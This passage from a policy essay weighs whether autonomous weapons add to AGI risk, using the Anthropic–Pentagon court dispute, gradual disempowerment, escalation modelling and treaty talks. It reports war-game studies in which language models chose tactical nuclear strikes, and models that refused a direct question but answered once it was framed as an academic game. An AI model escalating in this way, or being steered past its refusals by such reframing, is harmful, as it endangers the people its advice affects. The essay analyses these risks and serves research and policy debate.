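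On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers technology whose function somebody could "manipulate", and Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the law does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Hegseth posted that the ruling had "confirmed" the risk. Anthropic disagreed with the decision and pointed to its victory in California.

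On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

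The judges are deciding whether the government may exclude a supplier, not whether the army may use autonomous weapons. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can buy AI from a company that sets fewer conditions, much as China's leaders found another commander after General Xu refused.

### Weapons that fail and weapons that obey

Anthropic's argument about reliability is different from Amodei's argument about fingers on the button, and better technology affects them in opposite ways.

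Engineers can answer the objection that AI makes too many mistakes by improving drones until tests show that they confuse civilians with soldiers less often than human troops do. The same improvement strengthens the objection that one person could command a whole army, because a ruler can do much more with drones that work. An unreliable drone army would be a poor tool for a coup, since it might fire on the ruler's own supporters or fail to identify its targets.

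The remedies also differ. People worried about mistakes want better testing, and human supervision until the weapons pass. People worried about concentrated power want to limit who can give the orders, and they would keep those limits even for a drone that never made a mistake. Anthropic's stated reason for its contract term is the risk of mistakes, which would no longer apply if a future version of Claude became accurate enough. The concern about concentrated power in Amodei's essay would still apply.

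The Pentagon could also raise a concern about concentrated power. Unlike the president, Anthropic is not elected, and a company that decides which lawful missions an army's software will carry out has some power over the army. Davidson and colleagues include the heads of AI companies among the people who might stage a coup. In court, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version of Claude it had already delivered. According to lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges in the majority still thought it important that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

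Anthropic and the Pentagon also mean different things by "unreliable" in this dispute. Anthropic uses it for a machine that attacks the wrong target, and the Pentagon uses it for one that might decline an order, as the officers of Alpha did in 1991.

### When governments stop needing their citizens

People could lose the power to refuse without anyone staging a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if AI improved slowly and no AI or human plotted to take over. They argue that governments serve people reasonably well partly because of elections, but also because governments have always needed people, and that AI could remove that need.

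States have depended on citizens for work, taxes and military service. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to give soldiers and their families political rights. Even dictatorships face this pressure. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, whose authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law about two generations before the countries became democracies.

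If AI did most of the work, it would produce most of the tax revenue, and a government could neglect its people's education and health without losing much income. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people. Rentier states have less reason to listen to citizens, and they can use that income to keep the army and the elite loyal.

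The police and armed forces restrain a government in two further ways. If a government does too much harm to the part of the population that its soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse particular orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken both restraints. They also expect AI to predict unrest and stop it early, so that people lose revolution as a last resort.

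Governments would have ordinary reasons for making these changes. AI officials could work day and night, apply rules consistently and take no bribes. They would not build their own following or defy their superiors out of conscience. A state that kept humans in its army might also fear falling behind one that replaced them.

The result could at first seem pleasant, with less crime, better services and regular elections. But politicians would rely on AI to draft and explain laws, and citizens would find it harder to understand or influence what their government was doing. In the worst case, a state might come to treat its people as an inconvenience or a threat. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, and they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it.

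The argument relies mostly on history, and the history is mixed. Many oil states are dictatorships, but Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and several European countries did so later, without becoming less democratic as a result. So strong institutions can last for decades after losing one of their supports. These cases are only partly reassuring, because Norwegians still do Norway's work and American soldiers are still American citizens. No country has yet tried to remain a democracy without needing its people as workers or soldiers.

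### Weapons that work without firing

Armed machines could contribute to gradual disempowerment even if they never hurt anyone. People often win rights because their rulers fear what will happen if they refuse. In 1832, after riots in several cities, Britain's Parliament gave the vote to more men, and some members supported the change because they thought refusing might bring a revolution.

Suppose a government believes that ignoring a popular demand carries a 30 per cent chance of a successful revolt. It will make quite large concessions to avoid that risk. If it buys armed machines and the chance falls to 2 per cent, it will offer much less. The public can see this too, so fewer people protest. The machines can reduce the public's influence without ever being used, and casualty counts would miss this effect.

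There may be no obvious moment to object to replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons. An army might buy drones for a sensible purpose, such as defending a border, and later reduce the number of soldiers to save money. The government that made these decisions might not intend to threaten anyone, but a later one would inherit a force that could not refuse its orders.

Autonomous weapons are only one part of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. If a treaty abolished them, AI could still take over most jobs, provide most of the tax revenue and watch everybody. But a government that wanted to fire on a crowd would need human police or soldiers to do it. The weapons would therefore add most to the danger late in the process, once citizens had lost their economic influence and had little protection left except the chance that police or soldiers would refuse to shoot.

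### Could rivals keep each other in check?

Other countries would have drones too, so they could stop a ruler with a drone army from conquering the world, and they might one day free his subjects.

But foreign rivals do little for the people inside the country. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and no foreign power has freed its subjects. If every great power became a similar dictatorship, their armies might balance each other while almost nobody on Earth had any say in government. Competition could bring this about sooner by giving each state a reason to automate its forces before the others do.

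Dividing control of the machines within a country could help more. A state might put its army, police and border guards under separate commands, and Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Any one company could then build a secret loyalty into only some of the machines, and the rest might resist. But this plan would leave only a few people able to refuse orders, instead of thousands, and a dozen commanders could agree to divide power among themselves far more easily than an entire officer corps could.

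### Could machines refuse unlawful orders?

Engineers might also train drones to refuse unlawful orders. Such a drone could be a better safeguard than a soldier in some ways, because it has no family to threaten and would not join a coup just because someone told it that everyone else had.

A machine designed to refuse unlawful orders would have to recognise them, however, and plotters usually claim to be acting legally. The Soviet coup plotters of 1991 announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that the vice-president was taking over under the constitution. A machine that checked only whether its orders came from the proper office would have obeyed. Having it investigate whether Gorbachev was really ill would mean letting an armed robot make a political judgement, which many people would not want.

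Human soldiers also differ from one another. Some of the officers in Moscow obeyed, some stalled and some changed sides, and the plotters could not know in advance who would do what. A million drones with the same software would all respond to an order in the same way, so either all of them would refuse to join a coup, and it would fail, or none would. Whoever controlled the software could also retrain it to obey before giving the order.

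The Anthropic case suggests that governments may not welcome machines that refuse orders. The Pentagon demanded AI that it could put to all lawful uses, and a drone that rejected only illegal commands would meet that demand. But the Pentagon also treated uncertainty about whether a model would carry out a lawful task as a national-security risk, and any machine that judges legality for itself creates some of that uncertainty. In a court filing of 20 October, 17 former national security officials warned that the designation could discourage developers from building in safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The group included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser.

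### What a drone army can't do

Governing takes more than force. In March 1920, troops seized Berlin to overthrow Germany's elected government. The soldiers obeyed their leaders, the regular army would not fight them, and the government fled. But millions of workers went on strike, many civil servants ignored the new rulers, and the central bank refused to give them money. The coup lasted less than five days. Its leaders already had armed men who followed orders but lacked people to run the country, so drones would not have helped them much.

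Surveillance takes people too. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff and perhaps 180,000 informants, together roughly one person in 60 in a country of 16 million. It knew a great deal about the opposition, but on 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities had assembled thousands of police and soldiers but decided not to use force, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened.

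To govern without people's consent, a ruler today would have to replace soldiers, informants, officials and workers, and armed drones replace only the soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could eventually replace all four. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow, could replace soldiers and informants.

The public's power to resist a ruler depends a good deal on which groups AI replaces first. If armies automate while the economy still depends on human workers, a ruler might take the capital with drones and then lose to a general strike, as the leaders of the Kapp Putsch did in Berlin in 1920. If companies automate most work first, strikes will lose their power, and the public will depend much more on soldiers and police who can refuse orders.

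## Do autonomous weapons make war, and through war an AGI catastrophe, more likely?

Soldiers restrain their government abroad as well as at home. They seldom refuse to fight a foreign enemy, but leaders are slower to start a war when they will have to explain soldiers' deaths. Autonomous weapons weaken this restraint because they can fight in soldiers' place. They could therefore be a risk factor for an AGI catastrophe even if they killed few people themselves, because they might help to start a nuclear war or push governments to rush the development of AI.

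### Fewer soldiers to lose

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes it politically easier to attack another country. A government that invades a much weaker country faces less protest at home if few of its own citizens die. Two equally strong countries may start small clashes because they expect few of their own people to die, and these clashes can grow into a wider war.

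Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume that autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than human armies do, so their argument doesn't depend on malfunctions and gets stronger as the weapons improve. They also expect that weak countries may turn to terrorism and assassination if they can no longer kill an invader's soldiers.

Between 2004 and 2018 the United States carried out about 400 drone strikes in Pakistan, a country it was not at war with. It would probably not have sent troops on so many missions. Aguirre cites the American drone programme as evidence that attackers who risk less use violence more. But people piloted those drones remotely, so the United States reduced its risk without autonomous weapons. Aguirre accepts that piloted drones would give the United States most of the same advantages even if autonomous weapons were banned. Autonomy adds to the effect mainly where jamming would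 stop a piloted drone or where an army is short of pilots.

Bogosian objects that the same argument would count against body armour and battlefield medics, which also make war less deadly for soldiers. A reader replied that rivals sometimes agree to stay vulnerable. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could expect to survive a nuclear war it started.

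More wars would not necessarily mean more deaths. If half of the people who die in wars are civilians and robots replaced every soldier, each war would kill half as many people, so total deaths would rise only if the number of wars more than doubled. In a student paper, Bogosian modelled how governments might respond and found that robots would increase total deaths only if governments counted the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of the whole cost of war. He thought the overall effect could be good or bad, with robots doing more good in wars of national defence and more harm in foreign interventions. But a calculation about the average war leaves out the possibility that one of the extra wars becomes nuclear.

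### Too fast to stop

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. The fall ended after a Chicago exchange automatically halted trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices then recovered most of the loss. Autonomous weapons on opposing sides could also react to one another, but no authority above both armies could halt the battle in the same way.

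Suppose armed, uncrewed boats from two rival countries patrol the same strait. One turns sharply to avoid a fishing boat, the software on a rival boat classifies the turn as an attack and fires, and within seconds dozens of boats are shooting. The officers on both sides learn about the battle when it is nearly over, and then have to decide whether the enemy meant to start it.

Better engineering might not solve this problem. Aguirre points out that an army wants its weapons to be predictable to itself but not to its enemy. If an autonomous boat always turned away from nearby objects, an enemy could steer it into a trap with cheap decoys. Designers therefore have a reason to vary the boat's behaviour, which also makes it harder for its owner to predict. And because both sides keep their software secret, nobody can test how the two fleets would react to each other before they meet.

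An army could reduce the conflict between these aims by letting its boats vary their route while forbidding them to fire across a border. But an enemy that worked out the rule could shelter behind the border and shoot from there. In a long war, commanders would be tempted to relax any restriction the enemy had learned to exploit.

Bogosian expects machines to be at least as good as humans at avoiding errors by the time armies let them replace humans, which assumes that armies will wait until machines are that reliable. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that competition pushes states to field AI before it is safe. Each government fears that its rival will go first, even though everyone would be better off if they all held back. The trials of target-selecting drones in Ukraine fit this argument, since nobody has shown that such weapons can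 reliably obey the laws of war.

Hendrycks and colleagues use an incident from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 to show how close the world has come to nuclear war. American ships were dropping small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, and parts of it had reached 60°C. Its captain and political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. On any other Soviet submarine in the area, their agreement would have been enough. But Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla, happened to be aboard, and he persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow.

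The story only partly supports trusting people, because two of the three officers made the wrong choice. Arkhipov could correct them because they had time to argue. Fast machines would remove that time even if their judgement were no worse than the captain's.

### What a 10 per cent increase would cost

Aguirre estimated how many people this might kill. He took published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war between great powers over the next few decades, which ranged from about 0.5 to 20 per cent, and assumed that such a war would kill between one and seven billion people in its first year. He then supposed that autonomous weapons raised the chance by a tenth, for example from 10 to 11 per cent.

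The expected deaths are the extra chance of war multiplied by the number of people it would kill. At the low end, a tenth of 0.5 per cent of one billion is 500,000. At the high end, a tenth of 20 per cent of seven billion is 140 million, which Aguirre rounds to 150 million. Bogosian replied in the comments that both inputs were unlikely to be at their lowest or both at their highest. He took a tenth of 10 per cent of four billion and got 40 million.

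Autonomous weapons would also save soldiers' lives. Bogosian noted that about 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states. If automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives over thirty years. The last column of the table shows how large an increase in the chance of nuclear war would cancel out that benefit.

| Estimate | Chance of nuclear war | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths from a 10% relative increase | Relative increase that cancels 650,000 lives saved |
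|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 1 billion | 500,000 | 13% |
| Middle | 10% | 4 billion | 40 million | 0.16% |
| High | 20% | 7 billion | 140 million | 0.05% |

The highest estimate is 280 times the lowest. A factor of 40 comes from disagreement about how likely nuclear war is, and a factor of seven from disagreement about how many people it would kill. The only input that concerns autonomous weapons is the 10 per cent increase, which Aguirre chose as an illustration. If the true increase were 1 per cent, all of his results would be ten times smaller. If the weapons made nuclear war slightly less likely, the results would be lives saved rather than deaths.

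The number of people a nuclear war would kill is uncertain mainly because its effect on the climate is uncertain. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the countries it targeted. Estimates in the billions depend largely on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. By one estimate, a war with 100 bombs could put two billion people at risk of starvation, though scientists still disagree about models of nuclear winter.

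Bogosian conceded that a 10 per cent increase would outweigh the soldiers saved, but he considered 10 per cent too pessimistic. But on his own middle figures, an increase from 10 to 10.016 per cent would be enough, and nobody could measure so small a change. More people have died in wars since he wrote, but even doubling the number of lives saved would make little difference. Unless nuclear war is very unlikely, the value of autonomous weapons depends almost entirely on whether they make it more or less likely, and we can't tell which from the calculation.

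The calculation also counts only deaths in the first year, although some researchers cited by Maas and colleagues think the survivors might slowly die out or build a much worse society.

### When the casualties are machines

Bogosian argues that autonomous weapons might calm a crisis, because a country can accept money or an apology for a destroyed machine much more easily than for dead soldiers.

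This is roughly what happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes in response and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. But an Iranian general said his forces had chosen not to fire at a nearby American plane with 35 people aboard. So the absence of a crew may have made Iran more willing to shoot and the United States less willing to retaliate.

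Whether the world is safer then depends on the number of incidents. Suppose that shooting down a crewed plane has a 50 per cent chance of starting a war, and shooting down a drone only 5 per cent. Fourteen lost drones would be about as dangerous as one lost plane. Drones are more likely to increase the overall risk if countries treat them as disposable and shoot down each other's every week.

Bogosian also saw a contradiction between Aguirre's claims that leaders will regard autonomous weapons as safe to use and that the weapons will cause dangerous escalation. Both could be true if leaders misjudge the danger. Aguirre added that a victim might not know who had sent the weapons. Bogosian pointed out that this could prevent immediate retaliation, but it could also lead the victim to attack the wrong country.

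### Language models in war games

Researchers can test these ideas by simulating wars. In several recent studies, they put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary governments or asked the models for advice.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) tested five language models in games where one model ran all eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios, which were a peaceful start, an invasion and a cyberattack. The researchers did not tell the models that the events were simulated.

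All five models escalated at first, and none showed a significant tendency to de-escalate later. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up between 0.13 and 0.21 per cent of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat, and about 7 per cent of actions by a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. These models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues called their study a proof of concept, but it showed how much training can affect a model's decisions.

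Kenneth Payne of King's College London found much more nuclear use with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both leaders acted at the same time, and each announced an intention before secretly choosing an action, so they could bluff. Occasionally an "accident" replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew.

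Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 86 per cent of its games. Gemini did so in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents made its already extreme choices worse. Eight of the options were concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model chose them.

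GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. This suggests that good behaviour in calm conditions is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it is about to lose. But Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, and each model played only about a dozen games. Every game also had a winner, so the models may have treated surrender as losing a game instead of as a way to save millions of lives.

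The largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), found far less nuclear use. It covers about 380,000 answers from eight models. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that has developed military decision systems for the US government. In half of their 151 scenarios, the model faced a crisis and had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and asked every question five times.

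Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. They recommended using or threatening to use nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. When a model was asked the same question about a crisis five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others.

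The two studies' results differ partly because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 per cent of such games. That is still far below 64 to 86 per cent, so the design of the games must also matter. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the same model can look reckless or cautious depending on how researchers question it.

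Even the language of a prompt can change whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine models advised the only nuclear-armed country in a crisis. The researchers scripted the first nine rounds so that every model faced the same final decision, and changed only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

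These experiments can't show how often an AI would recommend nuclear war in a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts for comparison, and their multiple-choice questions left out options such as asking for more information. Even so, an army would want an adviser whose recommendations didn't depend on the language used or on chance. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nobody can yet verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

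### An adviser is not a weapon

None of the models in these studies was an autonomous weapon. A language model that recommends a nuclear threat has no effect unless a person or another system acts on it. The software in a Russian drone can direct a strike on a propane tank without anyone's approval, but it can't advise a government to go to war. The war games therefore provide very little evidence about whether autonomous weapons cause escalation, and even a perfect ban on such weapons would still allow language models to advise on military decisions.

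An AI adviser could still end up making the decisions. Rivera and colleagues warn that commanders might come to rely on its advice and follow it with little thought. Autonomous weapons could make this more likely, because if machines can fight a battle in two minutes, a general may have no time to consult human staff and may accept whatever the AI recommends.

### Six routes to nuclear war

Maas and colleagues thought military AI was much more likely to cause a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons than through drone swarms. They described six ways it could happen. The last column of the table gives an assessment of the part autonomous weapons would play in each.

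| Route | How it could lead to nuclear war | Role of autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes part in launch decisions | It authorises a launch after a false alarm. | None |
| Leaders have less time | They act before anyone can check a warning. | Indirect, by making battles faster |
| AI runs systems around the nuclear forces | A fault in a power grid or an intelligence computer spreads to them. | Small |
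| AI spreads false information | Leaders misread a crisis, perhaps because a third country wants them to. | None |
| AI helps hackers | A break-in to a command system looks like the start of an attack. | None |
| AI upsets the nuclear balance | One side thinks it can destroy the other's weapons first. | Direct, if armed drones hunt submarines or missiles |

Few governments seem to want the first route. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came closest to automation with a system called Perimeter. Once officers switched it on in a crisis, it could launch the country's missiles with only a few people involved if it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin.

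Drones could upset the nuclear balance by tracking submarines. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can retaliate even after a surprise attack, so its enemies have little to gain from attacking first. If drones could follow every submarine, that protection would disappear, and in a crisis the country might fire its missiles before it lost them. Maas and colleagues note that fear of such technology can be dangerous even if the technology doesn't work. But the drones would not have to carry weapons, because an ordinary torpedo could sink a submarine once they had found it.

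Autonomous weapons are therefore central to at most one of the six routes and contribute to another. Someone who mainly wants to prevent AI from causing a nuclear war has good reason to work on early-warning systems, computer security and giving leaders more time to decide, as well as on autonomous weapons.

### From war to AGI

A nuclear war would be a disaster, but not an AGI catastrophe. Autonomous weapons would add to AGI risk through war only if war, or the fear of it, changed how people build AGI.

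Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivalry between countries could make an AGI catastrophe more likely, and that a country might even risk human extinction to avoid its own defeat. For example, a government that expected to lose a war might order an AI company to skip six months of safety tests. It might also forbid researchers there to tell foreign laboratories about dangerous behaviour in the company's models.

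Bogosian doubts that autonomous weapons make much difference to this rivalry. He argues that countries would compete over AGI anyway because it would have so many uses, and that companies and universities, not armies, do the leading research. When a reader worried that military secrecy would hold back safety work, he replied that navies keep their warship designs secret without making cruise liners less safe. This comparison is weaker for AI, because an army and the public may use the same model. The Pentagon, for example, wanted to use Claude, which the public also uses.

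He also cited Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's mathematical model of an AI race, in which uncertainty about rivals' progress makes the race safer. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a stronger reason to skimp on safety than one that doesn't know where it stands. Military secrecy might slow the sharing of safety research, but if the model is right, it might also make the race less reckless.

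A race to build drones is also different from a race to build AGI. Software that recognises tanks more accurately does not bring AGI closer. The two races could affect each other through military budgets and mutual suspicion, but countries could in principle engage in either one without the other.

There is some historical evidence that war makes governments hurry. The United States built an atomic bomb in about three years, largely because it feared that Germany would build one first, and it carried on after Germany surrendered. Despite this urgency, its physicists took the time to calculate whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere.

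The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is more direct evidence, because a government penalised an AI company for restricting military use of its model. But those restrictions concerned what the military could do with Claude, not whether Claude pursued the goals its developers intended, and a military has its own reasons to want AI that stays under control. OpenAI's September 2026 pause in training its most capable models shows that a company in a competitive market will sometimes stop, though nobody knows whether its government would let it do so during a war.

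War could also delay AGI. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, and a war over the island might cut off the supply for years. That would give safety researchers more time, but governments might seize the remaining chips and use them in secret.

Even if war makes AGI more dangerous, the effect of autonomous weapons shrinks at each step from weapons to war to catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that these weapons raise the chance of a great-power war from 10 to 11 per cent, and that such a war would double the chance of an AGI catastrophe from 10 to 20 per cent. The overall chance of catastrophe would rise from 11 to 11.1 per cent. A large increase in the danger of war may therefore add little to AGI risk.

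An arms race that never led to war could add more risk than the extra wars, because it would affect every year of peace. If it made governments suspicious enough to raise the chance of an AGI catastrophe from 10 to 10.5 per cent even without a war, it would add more than four times as much risk.

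## Would a treaty on autonomous weapons help to govern AGI?

Rival governments can slow an arms race by agreeing to limits. Aguirre thinks that agreeing on limits for autonomous weapons would also be good practice for governing AGI. In 2020, his critics doubted that this practice would help with AGI. A conference in Geneva in November 2026 provides the best evidence so far about who was right.

### The case for a trial run

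In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre lists what the problems of autonomous weapons and AGI have in common. A country that fears falling behind has a reason to neglect safety, and developers keep their work secret. Governments are certain to be involved with the weapons and likely to be involved with AGI. People may lose control of systems they can't predict. Either technology may be dangerous at first because it works badly and later because it works well.

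Aguirre expects AGI to require agreements between military rivals, and he doubts that the institutions to make them could appear quickly. Existing bodies working on AI rules, such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, tend to leave out military questions because agreement is easier without them. They therefore get no practice at handling the national security disputes that would dominate an AGI race. A weapons treaty would provide some practice and set a precedent, since hostile powers would have accepted a common limit on what people may delegate to machines.

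Aguirre thought a treaty on autonomous weapons would be the easiest possible win in governing AI. When leading AI researchers voted on a list of principles for their field, the one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons got the most support. In a survey commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61 per cent of the public opposed the weapons and 22 per cent favoured them, although Aguirre assumed that most people knew little about the subject. Few companies were yet making money from anything a treaty might prohibit.

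Aguirre would start by prohibiting small drones that hunt people, because they are easy to abuse and offer major armies little advantage. He would have diplomats work out the harder cases. Countries could also agree on how to track the weapons that remained legal, restrict their spread and identify who used them.

### What the critics said

Bogosian replied that a complete ban would be poor preparation for AGI. He wanted to lay the groundwork for developing AGI safely rather than for banning it, and thought armies could learn how to build safe autonomous systems by building them. Aguirre answered that hardly anyone was proposing a complete ban, so engineers could still practise on defensive and non-lethal systems. The disagreement depends partly on what people want to do about AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, would find a ban a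 more useful precedent than a set of engineering standards.

Bogosian also thought that governments could agree more easily about civilian AI or supercomputers. Aguirre suspected that an agreement on something armies cared little about would set a weak precedent. Bogosian conceded that AI weapons looked like a fairly easy subject for military powers in 2020, but predicted that this would change as the weapons became more useful in battle.

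Other critics thought a weapons treaty would bind the wrong people. One saw a more than 30 per cent chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science, engineering or profitable services, which rules about warfare might not cover. Aguirre agreed that this was quite possible and that weapons talks would then matter less, but he wanted to prepare for several possibilities because nobody knew where AGI would come from. As the critics expected, the most capable AI so far has come from companies that sell it to the public. However, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a military may take a close interest in a commercial model.

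The critics also worried that an AI company that had put up with a costly and pointless rule about weapons might fight the next rule, even a badly needed one about AGI. Campaigners who had pushed for the pointless rule would find it harder to persuade anyone again. Aguirre thought that each agreement was more likely to make the next one easier, though he allowed that governments might have limited political capital. If he had to choose, he would prefer a treaty on powerful AI to one on weapons.

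Finally, the critics doubted that anyone had found a workable rule. International rules have to be simple, because countries that don't trust each other must be able to tell when somebody has broken them, but autonomy is complicated. A country could satisfy a rule requiring a human in the loop by paying someone to press "confirm" all day without understanding the targets. They wanted to see a workable proposal before a campaign, and pointed out that governments find it much harder to abolish a bad rule than to make one.

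Aguirre answered that armies would have some policy on these weapons even without a treaty. He said the rules would be difficult to draft, but that experts he had brought together to discuss them had produced plenty of good ideas. This is a fair reply to people who oppose any regulation, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that the public campaign came before the proposal.

### Landmines or germs?

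Bogosian asked whether people had learned much from the Ottawa Treaty, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, that would help with AGI. Aguirre thought this was the wrong comparison and preferred the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, because biology, like AI, has many peaceful uses. He thought the convention had helped avoid a catastrophic arms race and had left biotechnology companies better off than if the public had associated them with horrifying weapons.

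The convention's history is less encouraging than Aguirre suggests. The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it, joined it, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and might expose companies' secrets. AI companies would also worry that inspections might expose secrets about their models. The convention may have taught governments mainly that a promise without inspections can't stop a determined cheat.

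More than 160 countries have joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they thought they might need mines to stop a Russian invasion. Their decision fits Bogosian's prediction about weapons that become more useful. Countries might likewise leave an AGI treaty if they thought AGI would decide a war they were about to fight.

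### How the experts reached an agreement

The CCW is a parent treaty, and its members add protocols on particular weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among those covered so far. Any of the CCW's 128 members can block a decision.

Members review the whole treaty every five years. At the December 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing a majority from opening negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The conference agreed only to ten more days of discussion.

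In 2023 the members gave a group of government experts a firmer mandate: to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). In diplomacy, an instrument can be anything from a binding treaty to a voluntary declaration, so countries that disagreed about the goal could still work on the text.

The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted their report on 4 September 2026. Their Dutch chair presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting, for which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript. He said the agreed elements included a description of the weapons, confirmation that the laws of war apply to them, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on risk and accountability. An earlier draft, the GGE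 on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The American delegate said the group had long been unable to agree on such a description. The elements are not binding, but they give members shared terms for their debate.

Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had forced large changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. France's delegate said several subjects still needed work, such as how to test the weapons and how far a system may change the parameters of its own mission.

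Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and thought each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. A state could then count a person pressing "confirm" all day as human control. The United States asked for several more years of technical work and for voluntary exchanges about how armies apply the law. China said little beyond supporting the further development of rules and a mandate acceptable to everyone.

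### Six days in November

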